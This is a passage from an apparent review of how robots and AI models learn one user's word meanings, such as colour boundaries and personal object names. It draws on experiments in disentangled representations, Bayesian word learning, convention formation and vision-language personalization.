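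Classifiers that always choose from a closed list have no such zone, so they can group a gravy boat with the cups. If the user had taught "orange" and "yellow", a mustard block might fall between them, and the robot would leave it unlabelled rather than confidently mislabel it. The 2017 paper proposed that the robot then ask the user for a word. But the zone could annoy a user who calls every colour in that range either orange or yellow, because the robot would treat half the distance between the two words as unknown.

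There is no "unknown" zone beyond the outermost words, so an object at 5 would count as red, however odd it looked. The method works only if training places unfamiliar objects near zero. Hristov and colleagues expect this because the first part of the loss pulls everything towards zero and only the labelled words pull objects away from it.

### The same pictures with two sets of words

Hristov and colleagues trained the network twice on the same 3,500 computer-drawn pictures to see whether a user's words would change what it recorded. The pictures showed squares, hearts and ellipses in three sizes and eight colours, at various positions. The labels were "red", "blue", "small" and "big" in the first test, and "square", "heart", "small" and "big" in the second. The network was supposed to classify anything without a suitable word, such as an ellipse or a medium-sized object, as "unknown".

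In a third test, which used real objects, a person wearing an eye tracker sorted balls on a table, first into "juggling balls" and "orbs" and then by colour. Lego bricks and whiteboard pins also lay on the table, but the person didn't touch or name them. The test also included green objects and a yellow rubber duck that the system hadn't seen before.

The table compares the full system with two reduced versions. One was a classifier that learned only from labelled pictures and didn't have to redraw them. The other learned from the pictures without any words. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how often the system is right when it uses a word with how often it uses the word when it should. A perfect score is 1.

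| Test | Labels | Full system | Labelled pictures only | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn, first set | blue / red / unknown | 0.88 / 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.37 / 0.23 |
| Drawn, first set | big / small / unknown | 0.82 / 0.93 / 0.64 | 0.84 / 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.34 / 0.26 |
| Drawn, second set | heart / square / unknown | 0.70 / 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.20 / 0.33 / 0.32 |
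| Drawn, second set | big / small / unknown | 0.71 / 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.79 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.38 / 0.33 |
| Real objects | blue / red / yellow / unknown | 0.75 / 0.87 / 0.86 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.31 / 0.89 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.18 |
| Real objects | juggling ball / orb / unknown | 0.80 / 0.62 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.41 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.26 |

The words made a clear difference. With colour words, the system used its first number for colour, and with shape words, it used the same number for shape. The version without words did badly in every row, but the comparison is a little unfair because that version had no information about which of its four numbers should stand for colour. Hristov and colleagues therefore assigned the first number to the first group.

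The paper concludes that the classifier was worse than the full system at telling known from unknown objects, probably because it had never seen the unlabelled pictures. This is true in five of the six rows. For the colours of real objects, the full system scored 0.95 and the classifier 0.10. The exception is shape, where the classifier scored 0.67 on unknown objects and the full system 0.34. The classifier was also better at hearts and squares.

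One possible reason is that four numbers were too few for the second test. In the first test, two of them recorded colour and size, which left two for the object's horizontal and vertical position. In the second, shape and size took up two, which left only two for colour and both position coordinates, all of which the network needed to redraw the picture. Some of the colour information may have ended up in the number reserved for shape. The classifier didn't have to redraw anything, so it could ignore colour. If this explanation is right, a few more numbers would help, but Hristov and colleagues don't report trying that.

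The results for real objects are encouraging, especially because "orb" is an unusual word for a ball. But the 7,500 pictures showed only 15 objects, with shifts and noise added to make more pictures, so the scores are weak evidence that the system would recognise an orb it had never seen.

Learned features partly remove the limit that caused the duck error, since the network can use any visible difference that helps it predict the words or redraw the picture. But the person in the third test sorted the balls by function, and the system could learn that distinction only because juggling balls and orbs also looked different.

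### "Left of" and "softly"

Hristov, Angelov and colleagues (2019) later extended the method to spatial relations such as left and right, on and off, and in and out, in *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*. They used some of these relations on a PR2, a large two-armed robot. They aimed to learn meanings that people commonly agree on, and focused less on individual users. In the robot experiments, the system relied on a pre-trained model to find the objects in each picture.

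Hristov and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement*, studied words for how a robot should move. People guided a PR2 robot through 100 demonstrations of pressing on a table, each with a single label such as "soft", "fast" or "left". The system also recorded the effort in the robot's joints, which could distinguish soft presses from hard ones. When asked for "soft" presses, one version of the system generated suitable movements 92% of the time if trained with the labels and 4% if trained without them. Another version did about equally well with or without labels, so they weren't always necessary.

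Hristov and Ramamoorthy used their own rules to judge whether a movement was soft. This is a practical way to check thousands of generated movements, but it doesn't show whether the people who gave the demonstrations would have called those movements soft.

### Two users who disagree

None of these studies tested users who meant different things by the same word. The 2017 paper doesn't report how many people gave the demonstrations. Its colour words were red, yellow and blue, and they were taught with plain construction bricks. In the 2018 test with two sets of words, one set was about colour and the other about shape, while "small" and "big" meant the same in both, so the system adapted only to what a user chose to talk about.

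The studies also didn't compare their systems with a classifier pre-trained on other people's labels, the approach the 2017 paper had criticised. Such a classifier would probably have done well on red, yellow and blue bricks, because people rarely disagree about those colours. The 93% score shows that a system can start with no colour words and learn them from noisy demonstrations, but not that the learned meanings suit a user better than average usage would.

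A direct test would need two people who draw a colour boundary in different places, such as one who divides orange from yellow at a hue of 42° and another who does so at 50°. Each would teach a separate copy of the system with the same blocks, including some whose colours fall between the two boundaries. Each copy should then agree with its own teacher more often than the other copy or a pre-trained classifier does.

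Beating the pre-trained classifier could be difficult. With its boundary at 42°, it already labels 73% of objects spread evenly between 30° and 60° as the second person would. A system that learns from scratch will do better only if it places this person's boundary less than 8° from the true one, and a few blocks with noisy labels may not be enough for that. The first person's boundary is the same as the classifier's, so for them the new system can at best match the classifier.

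## What three examples can tell a learner about a word

A user points to a mustard-coloured cube and says "fep", a word the robot has never heard. "Fep" could mean that exact shade, any yellow or any cube, or it could be the name of this cube. Pointing at the same cube again wouldn't help, because all of these meanings fit it equally well.

Children face the same problem with nearly every noun. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) imagine a child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word could mean Max, all Dalmatians, all dogs, all animals or all spotted things. Yet two- and three-year-olds often get close to the right meaning after a few examples, even if nobody points out things that aren't dogs.

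### Three Dalmatians for Mr. Frog

To find out how people do this, Xu and Tenenbaum introduced 22 university students to Mr. Frog, a puppet who spoke another language and wanted help picking out objects. The students saw one or three pictures labelled with a made-up word, then picked out other things the word named from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. For a Dalmatian, the 24 pictures included matches at three levels: two more Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals. Green peppers and yellow trucks had matches at the same levels.

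Two further experiments, each with 36 children aged three and four, used toys. In one, the children picked freely from the 24 toys. In the other, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. The table shows how often people chose the matches at each level, averaged over the animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Learners | Examples | Same narrow kind (Dalmatians) | Same everyday kind (other dogs) | Same broad kind (other animals) |
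|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | Three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, free choice | One | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| Children, free choice | Three of one narrow kind | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Children, yes or no | One, named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, yes or no | Three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

After one Dalmatian, adults usually included the other dogs, but after three they rarely did. The second and third Dalmatians are consistent with the meaning "dog", so the adults can't have rejected that meaning by elimination. Xu and Tenenbaum propose that people notice a suspicious coincidence, because it would be odd for three feps in a row to be Dalmatians if "fep" meant "dog". More varied examples led adults to infer broader meanings. After three different kinds of dog, they chose 91% of the other dogs, and after three different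 kinds of animal, they chose 87% of the other animals.

### The size principle

The coincidence is suspicious only if the examples come from the word's own range. Suppose the user picks them at random from everything the word covers. If it covers 100 objects, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being the next example, and if it covers 10, each has a 1 in 10 chance. For a range of size $s$, the probability of $n$ particular examples is therefore

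$$P(\text{examples} \mid \text{range}) = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^n$$

as long as they all lie inside the range. If any of them lies outside, the probability is zero. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*.

Suppose the robot considers only two meanings for "fep": a narrow range of hues from 45° to 50°, which covers mustard shades, and a broad one from 42° to 62°, which covers most yellows. (Both ranges are invented.) The robot also needs a *prior*, its estimate of how probable each meaning is before it sees the user's examples. If most colour words cover broad ranges, it might start with odds of 9 to 1 for the broad meaning. The broad range is four times as wide as the narrow one, so each mustard-coloured example divides those odds by four.

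| Examples so far | Odds, broad to narrow | Probability of the broad meaning | Probability of the narrow meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| One | 9 to 4 | 69% | 31% |
| Two | 9 to 16 | 36% | 64% |
| Three | 9 to 64 | 12% | 88% |

To decide about a new object, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include it. A lemon-yellow block at 58° fits only the broad meaning, so the probability that it is a fep falls from 69% after one example to 12% after three. The adults' choices of other dogs fell by a similar amount, but the match is partly luck because the ranges and the prior are made up.

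The same arithmetic can distinguish a colour word from a shape word. Suppose 40 of the blocks in a toy box are cubes and 6 are mustard-coloured, and the user calls three different mustard cubes "fep". Each of those cubes had a 1 in 40 chance of being picked if the word means "cube" and a 1 in 6 chance if it means "mustard", so the three examples favour the colour by (40/6)³, or about 300 to 1.

But if the box contains only three mustard cubes, a meaning that covers just those three beats "mustard" by (6/3)³, or 8 to 1. However many examples the user gives, the meaning that covers only those examples always fits best. A robot that initially treated every possible set of objects as equally likely would therefore never apply a word to anything new. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, a learner needs a prior that favours a fairly small number of sensible meanings.

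The robot also has to count examples correctly. In the last experiment with children, they heard a name three times while seeing either one toy or three, and only those who saw three toys narrowed the word's meaning. If a robot counted each of the 60 pictures an eye tracker takes per second as a new example, one second of looking at a single mustard block would make the robot practically certain of the narrow meaning. The Edinburgh robot didn't calculate such probabilities, but kept the features that varied least.

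### Do people follow the arithmetic?

Other researchers have questioned whether people reason this way. Spencer and colleagues found that the narrowing disappeared, or even reversed, when the examples appeared one at a time instead of together. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each to find out why.

The order of the trials mattered most. When participants saw single examples first, their choices after one and three examples differed by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, a large effect, whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time. When the sets of three came first, the difference vanished or slightly reversed. Participants who had already seen three Dalmatians with one name tended to keep to Dalmatians when they later saw only one. Lewis and Frank suggest that these participants still had the earlier examples in mind, so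 they didn't treat the single Dalmatian as the only one they had seen.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the same data and found that timing had a separate effect. People applied words more broadly when the examples appeared one at a time, which the size principle does not explain. The principle predicts that six examples will narrow a meaning more than three do. In the colour example, the probability of the narrow meaning would rise from 88% to 99.8%. But Spencer and colleagues found no significant change when they doubled the number of examples shown one at a time.

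In Caplan's alternative model, a learner builds one meaning from the features that stand out instead of comparing all the possible meanings. If three Dalmatians appear together, their shared spots count three times, so a plain brown dog doesn't fit the meaning well. If they appear one at a time, the learner may form the meaning "dog" from the first and keep it, because the other two don't contradict it.

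This is a serious objection to the size principle as an account of how people learn words. It matters less for a robot, which can do the arithmetic whether or not people do. But the robot's teacher is its user, and the arithmetic gives reliable results only if its assumption about how the user chose the examples is right.

### The only three blocks on the table

Suppose the user is clearing a table that holds only three mustard blocks, and calls each one "fep" while picking it up. There was no lemon-yellow block to name, so the user would have said the same thing under either meaning. The odds should stay at 9 to 1 for the broad meaning. A robot that applied the size principle anyway would give the narrow meaning a probability of 88%.

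Suppose the table holds ten yellow blocks, three of them mustard-coloured, and the user picks out those three as feps. If "fep" covered all ten, a random choice of three would produce that set one time in 120. The odds become 120 to 9 in favour of the narrow meaning, "mustard-coloured", or about 93%. So the robot should record which objects the user could have named but didn't.

Children and adults seem to allow for this. In a companion study that Xu and Tenenbaum describe, an experimenter showed some learners three very similar objects and called each one a fep. For other learners, the experimenter named only the first object and then asked them to find two more feps, promising children a sticker if they got both right. These learners picked close matches to be safe, and the experimenter confirmed their choices. Both groups ended up with three similar feps, but only the first group narrowed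 the word's meaning. The second group had chosen the similar objects themselves, so the similarity gave them no reason to think the meaning was narrow.

A robot that picks up mustard blocks and asks whether each one is a fep is in the same position as the second group. Three "yes" answers would not change the odds between the two meanings, but asking about the lemon-yellow block would show which one is right.

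### Showing and doing

Users may choose more helpful examples when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching someone what "even numbers" are. If the examples are drawn at random from the same list of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} is as likely as {2, 18, 202}, but {2, 2, 2} could leave a learner thinking that "even number" means 2.

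Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach tasks in this way by asking 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant two points, and the participants knew which. Half only tried to score well. The other half also knew that another person would watch their route and use it to cross a different grid.

The people who were showing took detours through more of the safe colours and returned to tiles they had already crossed an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those who were just doing the task. A standard program that works out the value of each colour from people's routes learned more accurately from showing than from doing, even though the detours would look pointless to an observer who assumed that everyone takes the shortest route.

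A robot often can't tell whether its user is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake an ordinary user for a teacher or a teacher for an ordinary user. In their example, a robot that already knows people may walk on the pavement watches a person to learn whether the grass is allowed too. If it is, someone who is just going somewhere will use either surface equally often, while a teacher will always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

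Suppose the robot starts out undecided and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person isn't teaching will conclude there is still a 1 in 3 chance that the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes the person is teaching will be certain that it isn't allowed. If the person was just walking to the shops, the second robot has become certain on very weak evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in general, it is at least as bad to see teaching where there is none as to miss it. Call a person who isn't teaching $H_0$ and one who is $H_1$. The robot $R_0$ makes the best possible use of what $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ makes the best possible use of what $H_1$ does. If $U_{ij}$ measures how well person $H_i$ and robot $R_j$ do together, then

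$$U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The first step holds because $H_1$ changes their behaviour in a way that helps $R_0$, or at least does no harm. The second holds because $R_0$ is the best robot for $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better. The proof applies whenever the person and the robot succeed or fail together, so it covers learning a word as well as learning a rule about grass.

When the person is teaching, $R_1$ should do at least as well as $R_0$. Milli and Dragan tested this on the routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment and found that $R_1$ did slightly worse, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone just doing the task. This can't be the whole explanation, because $R_1$ still beat $R_0$ in simulations with that mixture of people.

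The size principle assumes less about the user than $R_1$ does, since it requires only that the user choose examples at random from the word's range. But it can go wrong in the same way, as it did with the three blocks on the table. It would be safest to apply the principle only when the user had other objects to choose from and has said that they are teaching. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that showing depends on both sides understanding that the person means to convey something. A robot could help by making it obvious when it is learning a word.

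### Five objects that would teach "fep"

Some examples are informative no matter how the user chose them. If the user says that the lemon-yellow block at 58° is *not* a fep, the word can't have the broad meaning. The learner can therefore decide between the two meanings from one mustard block and this counterexample, which it could not do from three mustard blocks.

With more than two possible meanings, the best counterexample is a near miss, something just outside the word's range. Suppose a mug at 50° is a fep and a block at 60° isn't. The boundary could be anywhere in the 10° between them, and if all positions are equally likely, a guess in the middle will be off by 2.5° on average. A near miss at 54° reduces the average error to 1°. But people's answers are least consistent close to a boundary.

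Contrasts can show which feature a word is about. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment by Carey and Bartlett in which an adult showed children a blue tray and an olive-green one and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out that "chromium" meant the olive colour, and about half still remembered its meaning some five weeks later. The robot would likewise learn from "the fep cube, not the blue cube" that "fep" is a colour, but not whether a fep thing can also be yellow. A robot that allowed each object only one colour word would wrongly rule this out for a user who thinks of fep as a kind of yellow.

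The objects should also differ in everything that doesn't matter to the word's meaning. A mustard cushion rules out "cube", "wooden" and the name of one particular block. A user could do all of this with five objects.

| Object | Hue | User's answer | Main meanings it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden cube | 47° | fep | Colours and shapes that don't fit it |
| Wool cushion | 45° | fep | "Cube", "wooden", the name of the first cube |
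| China mug | 50° | fep | Ranges of hue that stop short of 50° |
| Wooden cube | 54° | not fep | All yellows |
| Wooden cube | 41° | not fep | Ranges that extend into orange |

These answers narrow each end of the range to a 4° interval. The two counterexamples have the same shape and material as the first fep, so the robot can tell that their colour disqualifies them.

Telling the robot that fep is a dull, brownish yellow would work only if it shared the user's meanings of "dull", "brownish" and "yellow". *Show or Tell?* compared explanations with demonstrations in a teaching game in which teacher and learner didn't always perceive the same things. This mismatch harmed explanations more, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. A camera and a human eye often differ in this way, which favours showing the objects. But few users will have a mustard cushion and two near-miss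 cubes within reach, and even fewer will think to fetch them.

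## Adjusting a pre-trained model to one person

A robot that starts with average usage needs less teaching than one that starts with no words. It can fetch most yellow things on its first day, and its user only has to supply examples where their boundary for "yellow" differs from the average. Average usage is the robot's prior, and the user's examples update it.

For a boundary on a single scale, one formula does this. Suppose that people's boundaries between orange and yellow follow a bell curve with average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The robot has $n$ readings of this user's boundary, with average $\bar{x}$, and each reading misses the true boundary by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. (To get a reading, the robot could watch the user sort a row of blocks and take the hue halfway between the last orange block and the first yellow one.) The best estimate of the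 boundary is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\mu_0/\tau^2 + n\bar{x}/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

The estimate weights the prior and each reading by one over the square of its spread, so more precise evidence counts for more. In the colour example, the average boundary is 42° and the user's is 50°. If people's boundaries have a spread of 5° and the readings a spread of 4° (both invented), the prior has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, and each reading 1/16, or 0.0625. One reading of 50° therefore moves the estimate 61% of the way from 42° to 50°, and three such readings move it 82%.

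| Readings, averaging 50° | Estimated boundary | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Objects between 30° and 60° mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0° | 5.0° | 27% |
| One | 46.9° | 3.1° | 10% |
| Three | 48.6° | 2.1° | 5% |
| Ten | 49.5° | 1.2° | 2% |

More pooled labels could never get this user below the 27% in the first row.

Users seldom sort blocks into rows, but a single surprising remark can also move the estimate. If the user calls a block at 45° orange, a similar calculation with the same spreads moves the boundary from 42° to 46.4°. If the user calls a block at 35° orange, the boundary moves only to 43.0°, because most people would also call that block orange.

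The table makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that the readings average exactly 50°. A single real reading will typically be off by 4°. For this user, combining it with the prior also gives a typical error of about 4°, because the pull towards 42° adds as much error as the prior removes by reducing random variation. For a user whose boundary is at 42°, the typical error falls from 4° to 2.4°. With these spreads, the prior improves on a single reading for about nine users in ten, and the exceptions are the users whose boundaries are furthest from 42°.

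The noise in the readings may also exceed 4°. If the readings varied 1.3 times as much as people's boundaries do, as in Parraga and Akbarinia's experiment, the noise would be 6.5°. Three readings would then move the estimate only to 47.1°, leaving 10% of the objects mislabelled.

### One odd reading

Suppose the user sorts the blocks under a reddish lamp, and the first reading is 62°. A robot without a prior would set its boundary there and call lemons orange. A robot with the prior starts with an estimate that is too low, and the reading moves it to 54.2°, which is 4.2° too high. If the next two readings are both 50°, the estimate falls to 51.9°.

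The prior weakens the effect of an odd reading, but the formula gives every first reading the same 61% weight, however strange it is. The robot could catch unusual readings by comparing the first one with the distribution predicted for a new user, which has a mean of about 42° and a standard deviation of 6.4°, combining the spread between people with the noise. A reading at least 20° from the mean would occur for about one user in 550, so the robot could reasonably ask about the lamp before using the reading.

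### A listener that learned in 24 turns

Most word meanings can't be reduced to one number, and a neural network stores them in millions of numbers at once. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to such a network in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*. In their example, a patient first asks a visiting nurse for the back-pain medicine in a small blue bottle in the bathroom, and after a week just asks for the "back meds".

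Their system started as a captioning model, a network that learns to describe photographs from a large collection of captions by many people. If $\Theta$ stands for this general usage, $\theta^i$ for the usage of partner $i$, and $D^i$ for what that partner has said so far, then

$$P(\theta^i \mid D^i, \Theta) \propto P(D^i \mid \theta^i)\, P(\theta^i \mid \Theta)$$

The last factor is the prior and the one before it is the evidence, as in the hue formula. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so the system started from the pre-trained numbers and adjusted them slightly after every turn.

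The researchers tested it with a *repeated reference game*. A speaker and a listener see the same four photographs in different orders. The speaker describes one, the listener picks one, and both then learn whether the choice was right. The speaker describes each photograph six times, for a total of 24 turns.

The system calculated how likely it would be to caption each of the four photographs with the speaker's words, and picked the one with the highest probability. After learning the right answer, it adjusted itself to make those words more likely for that photograph and less likely for the other three. It also trained on parts of the message to prepare for shorter ones. If "two men are sitting on a bench" had worked, for example, it also learned from "two men" and "a bench".

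Hawkins and colleagues made the game hard by grouping photographs that the network represented similarly. With 57 human speakers, the system's accuracy rose from 37% in the first round, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 93% in the last. A copy that didn't adapt stayed just above chance given the same messages. This comparison may slightly understate how well the copy would do with its own speakers, because people who saw their listener fail every time might have tried different words. Still, the speakers who changed their descriptions the most did worse, so changes in wording probably don't explain the gain.

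Two safeguards kept the system from adapting too much to a few messages. The first was rehearsal, in which each adjustment also used examples from earlier turns so that the latest message didn't dominate. The second protected general language. After a few dozen adjustments for one speaker, a network can lose its ability to describe anything else, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. To limit this, training penalised any change that an adjustment made to the system's word choices for unrelated photographs. Accuracy on other sets of photographs fell by 2% over a game with this penalty, compared with 10% without it.

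This penalty suits "back meds", because learning that phrase shouldn't change the meaning of any other. It suits "yellow" less well. If a user calls a mustard block orange, the change should carry over to mustard cushions and mugs, but the penalty discourages any change on other pictures. Hawkins and colleagues recognise this tension. They would like what a system learns to spread gradually to similar objects and partners, but they leave open how to do this.

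### Newer models in the same game

Current assistants usually adapt to a user without changing the network's weights. The earlier turns of a conversation stay in the model's input, and the model can use them as examples. Because the weights don't change, the model keeps its general language ability, but it loses what it has picked up about the user when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it.

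In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models this way, using messages from 54 recorded games between people. As a listener, GPT-4 improved slightly, from 88.9% accuracy in the first round to 91.2% in the last, a change small enough to be chance. When it saw each message without the earlier turns, its accuracy fell over the rounds from 87.5% to 83.8%, because the speakers' messages became shorter and harder to understand without the history.

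GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100% in an easier version that showed the four pictures only once and kept their labels fixed. Hua and Artzi point out that a model could succeed in this version without looking at the pictures, by remembering which label went with similar words before. A robot that learned "back meds" this way might have learned "the second bottle from the left", and would bring the wrong medicine after someone rearranged the shelf.

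When the models were the speakers, none developed shorthand on its own. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini wrote longer messages as the game went on. They produced short, consistent messages only when explicitly instructed to shorten them, reuse earlier words and then stick to the result. The people in Brennan's experiments needed no such instructions.

Training can teach a model to refer to things more briefly after the first mention. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned first at length and later briefly. They then trained small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama to prefer the brief version for later mentions. In a text-only game, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama shortened its messages by 14%.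 People got down to about 17 characters. The training barely changed scores on a broad test of general ability, which rose by 0.2 points for Gemma and fell by 0.8 for Llama.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model without using human conversations. The model wrote four descriptions of a picture, another model guessed the picture from each, and the first was trained to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess. With human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while its success rate rose by about 15%. Training for success alone made the messages 7% longer. Standard assistants haven't been rewarded for brevity, which may be why they don't pick up a partner's shorthand.

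Two people or models can share words without having adapted to each other, because they are describing the same thing. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had pairs of GPT-5 models describe abstract shapes to each other, and compared them with recordings of human pairs. They then created sham pairs by matching what one player said about a shape with what a player from a different game said about it. If real partners share more words than sham ones, they must have learned something from each other.

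Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were nearly seven times higher for real partners than for sham ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained one in both cases. The models found the right shape in 95% of rounds, but used descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch", in turns about eight times as long as a person's. With the rate already near its maximum, this measure could miss a small amount of adaptation. The models also had less chance to adapt, because each shape came up about 1.7 times per game, compared with 3.9 for people.

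Models also lacked this ability in other tests. *TRACE* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of leading models formed no comparable shared names. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) also paired people with models, which is closer to the case of a user and a robot. They collected 356 dialogues about objects without obvious names and concluded that the models couldn't build shared references smoothly with a partner.

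### Teaching a model "my mug"

Other researchers have taught vision-language models to recognise particular things that belong to one user, such as a mug or a dog, from a few photographs. The simplest method is to put the photographs in the model's input with a name. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) was an early version for robots. A simulated arm received instructions containing invented words such as "dax" and "blicket", with pictures of what they meant, and had to use the words immediately.

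Adding a new mug this way takes no training, but the model has to process every photograph again with each request. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models with In-context Prompt Tuning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that models respond unpredictably to small sets of examples. If the mug stands on the same kitchen counter in every photograph, the model may also treat the counter as part of what the name means, just as the Edinburgh robot treated size as part of the meaning of "cube".

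Their remedy compares two photographs of the same object, such as a mug. Each photograph becomes a list of numbers, and subtracting one list from the other should cancel out the mug and leave mostly what changed, such as the light or the background. Training then discourages the mug's own list from pointing in the direction of these differences. Suppose the list is (3, 2) and earlier subtractions have shown that the second number varies with the lighting. Training would push the list towards (3, 0). This works only if the photographs differ in the right ways, so five pictures taken from the same chair give the method few differences to remove.

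Another method trains the model to use a new word for the mug. In *Gate-and-Merge*, Ding and Yao (2026) gave each object its own word and a small *adapter*, a set of adjustments that the system can switch on or off. They used ten photographs of each object and, as counterexamples, about a hundred of similar-looking things. The underlying model doesn't change, so switching the adapter off restores the original, which protects against forgetting.

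When two adapters are on at once, for instance because the picture shows both the mug and the dog, they may interfere by changing the same number inside the model in opposite directions. Ding and Yao first discard many of the adjustments at random and enlarge the rest to compensate. Then, for each number, they average only the adjustments that have the same sign as the total. If three adapters would change a number by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, the total is positive, so the system drops the −0.1 and applies the average of the other two, +0.25.

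A third approach stores information about the objects outside the model and looks it up when needed. In *Ego* (Seifi, Gardier and colleagues, 2026), the model describes a new object in a few keywords, and the system saves the parts of the photograph that the model relied on most for those keywords. The system therefore leaves out most of the background and doesn't have to process the whole photograph again later.

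Looking up an object gets harder when a user owns several similar ones. A stored note that a mug is white with a blue rim doesn't help if two mugs fit it. *ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) has the model compare the stored objects in pairs and write down what distinguishes them. Twenty objects require 190 comparisons, though the system can limit them to the most similar pairs. Given a new picture, the system makes a shortlist, uses the saved distinctions to decide between each pair of candidates, and picks the object chosen most often. Five candidates require ten decisions.

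Yu and Kweon tested this on bird species chosen for their similarity and report that it clearly beat earlier methods, especially on the most confusable species. The other three 2026 papers also report beating earlier methods. Seifi and colleagues found that researchers in this field use different datasets, test pictures and measures, so these results can't show which of the four methods is best.

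*MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for the underlying models. It has 111 subjects (people, animals, objects and fictional characters), with five reference photographs of each, and about 10,000 questions. Some questions ask whether a named subject is in a new picture, and others require both the picture and what the model has learned about the subject. In the main experiments, 23 models received either two of the photographs or a one-sentence description, then answered either straight away or after ten turns of unrelated conversation.

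| What the models received or had to do | Straight away | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, after a one-sentence description | 63.8% | 57.9% |
| All questions, after two photographs | 57.8% | 52.6% |
| Recognising objects, models with public weights | 75.7% | 72.0% |
| Recognising objects, commercial models | 79.1% | 67.3% |

Humans scored 92.1%. The overall averages understate how well the models recognised mugs, because they include questions about people's likes and dislikes and because some commercial models refused to identify people. For objects, the main problem was that the commercial models' scores fell by almost 12 points over ten turns of unrelated chat. The tests used models from the time of GPT-4o, so current ones may well do better.

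The advantage of descriptions over photographs may not hold for every user. A model wrote the descriptions in *MMPB* and annotators corrected them, so the wording was probably conventional. A user who draws the boundaries between colours in unusual places might write a description that points the model to the wrong mug, so photographs could be safer for that user.

### Naming a mug and moving a boundary

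All these methods attach a new name to something. Changing which colors count as "yellow" is a different task, and a method's success in learning "my mug" is weak evidence that it can do this.

To redefine "yellow", a model has to override a meaning it learned from millions of captions, while "my mug" has no earlier meaning. The models in Wu and Xiao's test likewise made more errors on redefined words than on made-up ones. "My mug" also refers to only one object, so the model just has to recognise that object in other pictures, whereas it has to apply "yellow" to things the user has never shown it. Adding a name doesn't change what existing words mean, but raising the lower limit of "yellow" from 42° to 50° also means extending "orange" by 8°.

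The bird test comes closer to measuring whether a model can learn where a user draws a word's boundary, because a species has many members and the model sees a different bird each time. But biologists have settled the boundaries between species, and these are the same for every user, so the test can't show whether a model has learned one user's boundary. *MMPB* and *VIMA* don't measure this either. A model could get a perfect score on recognising a user's mustard mug and still bring it when the user, who doesn't call mustard yellow, asks for the yellow one.

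Stored photographs might even mislead the system. Suppose the user has shown it a mustard-coloured block, calling it "orange", and a lemon-yellow mug, calling it "yellow". A mustard-coloured mug then appears. If the system retrieves the most similar photograph, it may pick the lemon-yellow mug because of its shape and wrongly label the new mug "yellow". The system needs a record that only colour matters for the word "orange". The pairwise notes in *ReCoG* could perhaps provide one if a designer used them to compare "orange" with "yellow" instead of one object with another.

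A direct test would be fairly easy to build. A user would label three blocks near their own boundary for "orange", and the model would then name the color of cushions, mugs and boxes in three ranges of hue. Between 42° and 50°, its answers should change to "orange". From 30° to 42° and from 50° to 60°, its answers should stay the same, as should its use of "green" and "blue". The score should cover all three ranges, because a model that calls everything orange would do well on the first and a model that ignores the user would do well on the other two.

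A designer who didn't want to rely on the model for this could store the boundary outside it. Ordinary software can measure an object's hue in a picture and compare it with the formula's estimate. This method is transparent and easy to correct, but it works only for words that depend on something the software can measure. For "cup" or "squidgy", the designer would first have to find the right measurements.

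### Two users of one robot

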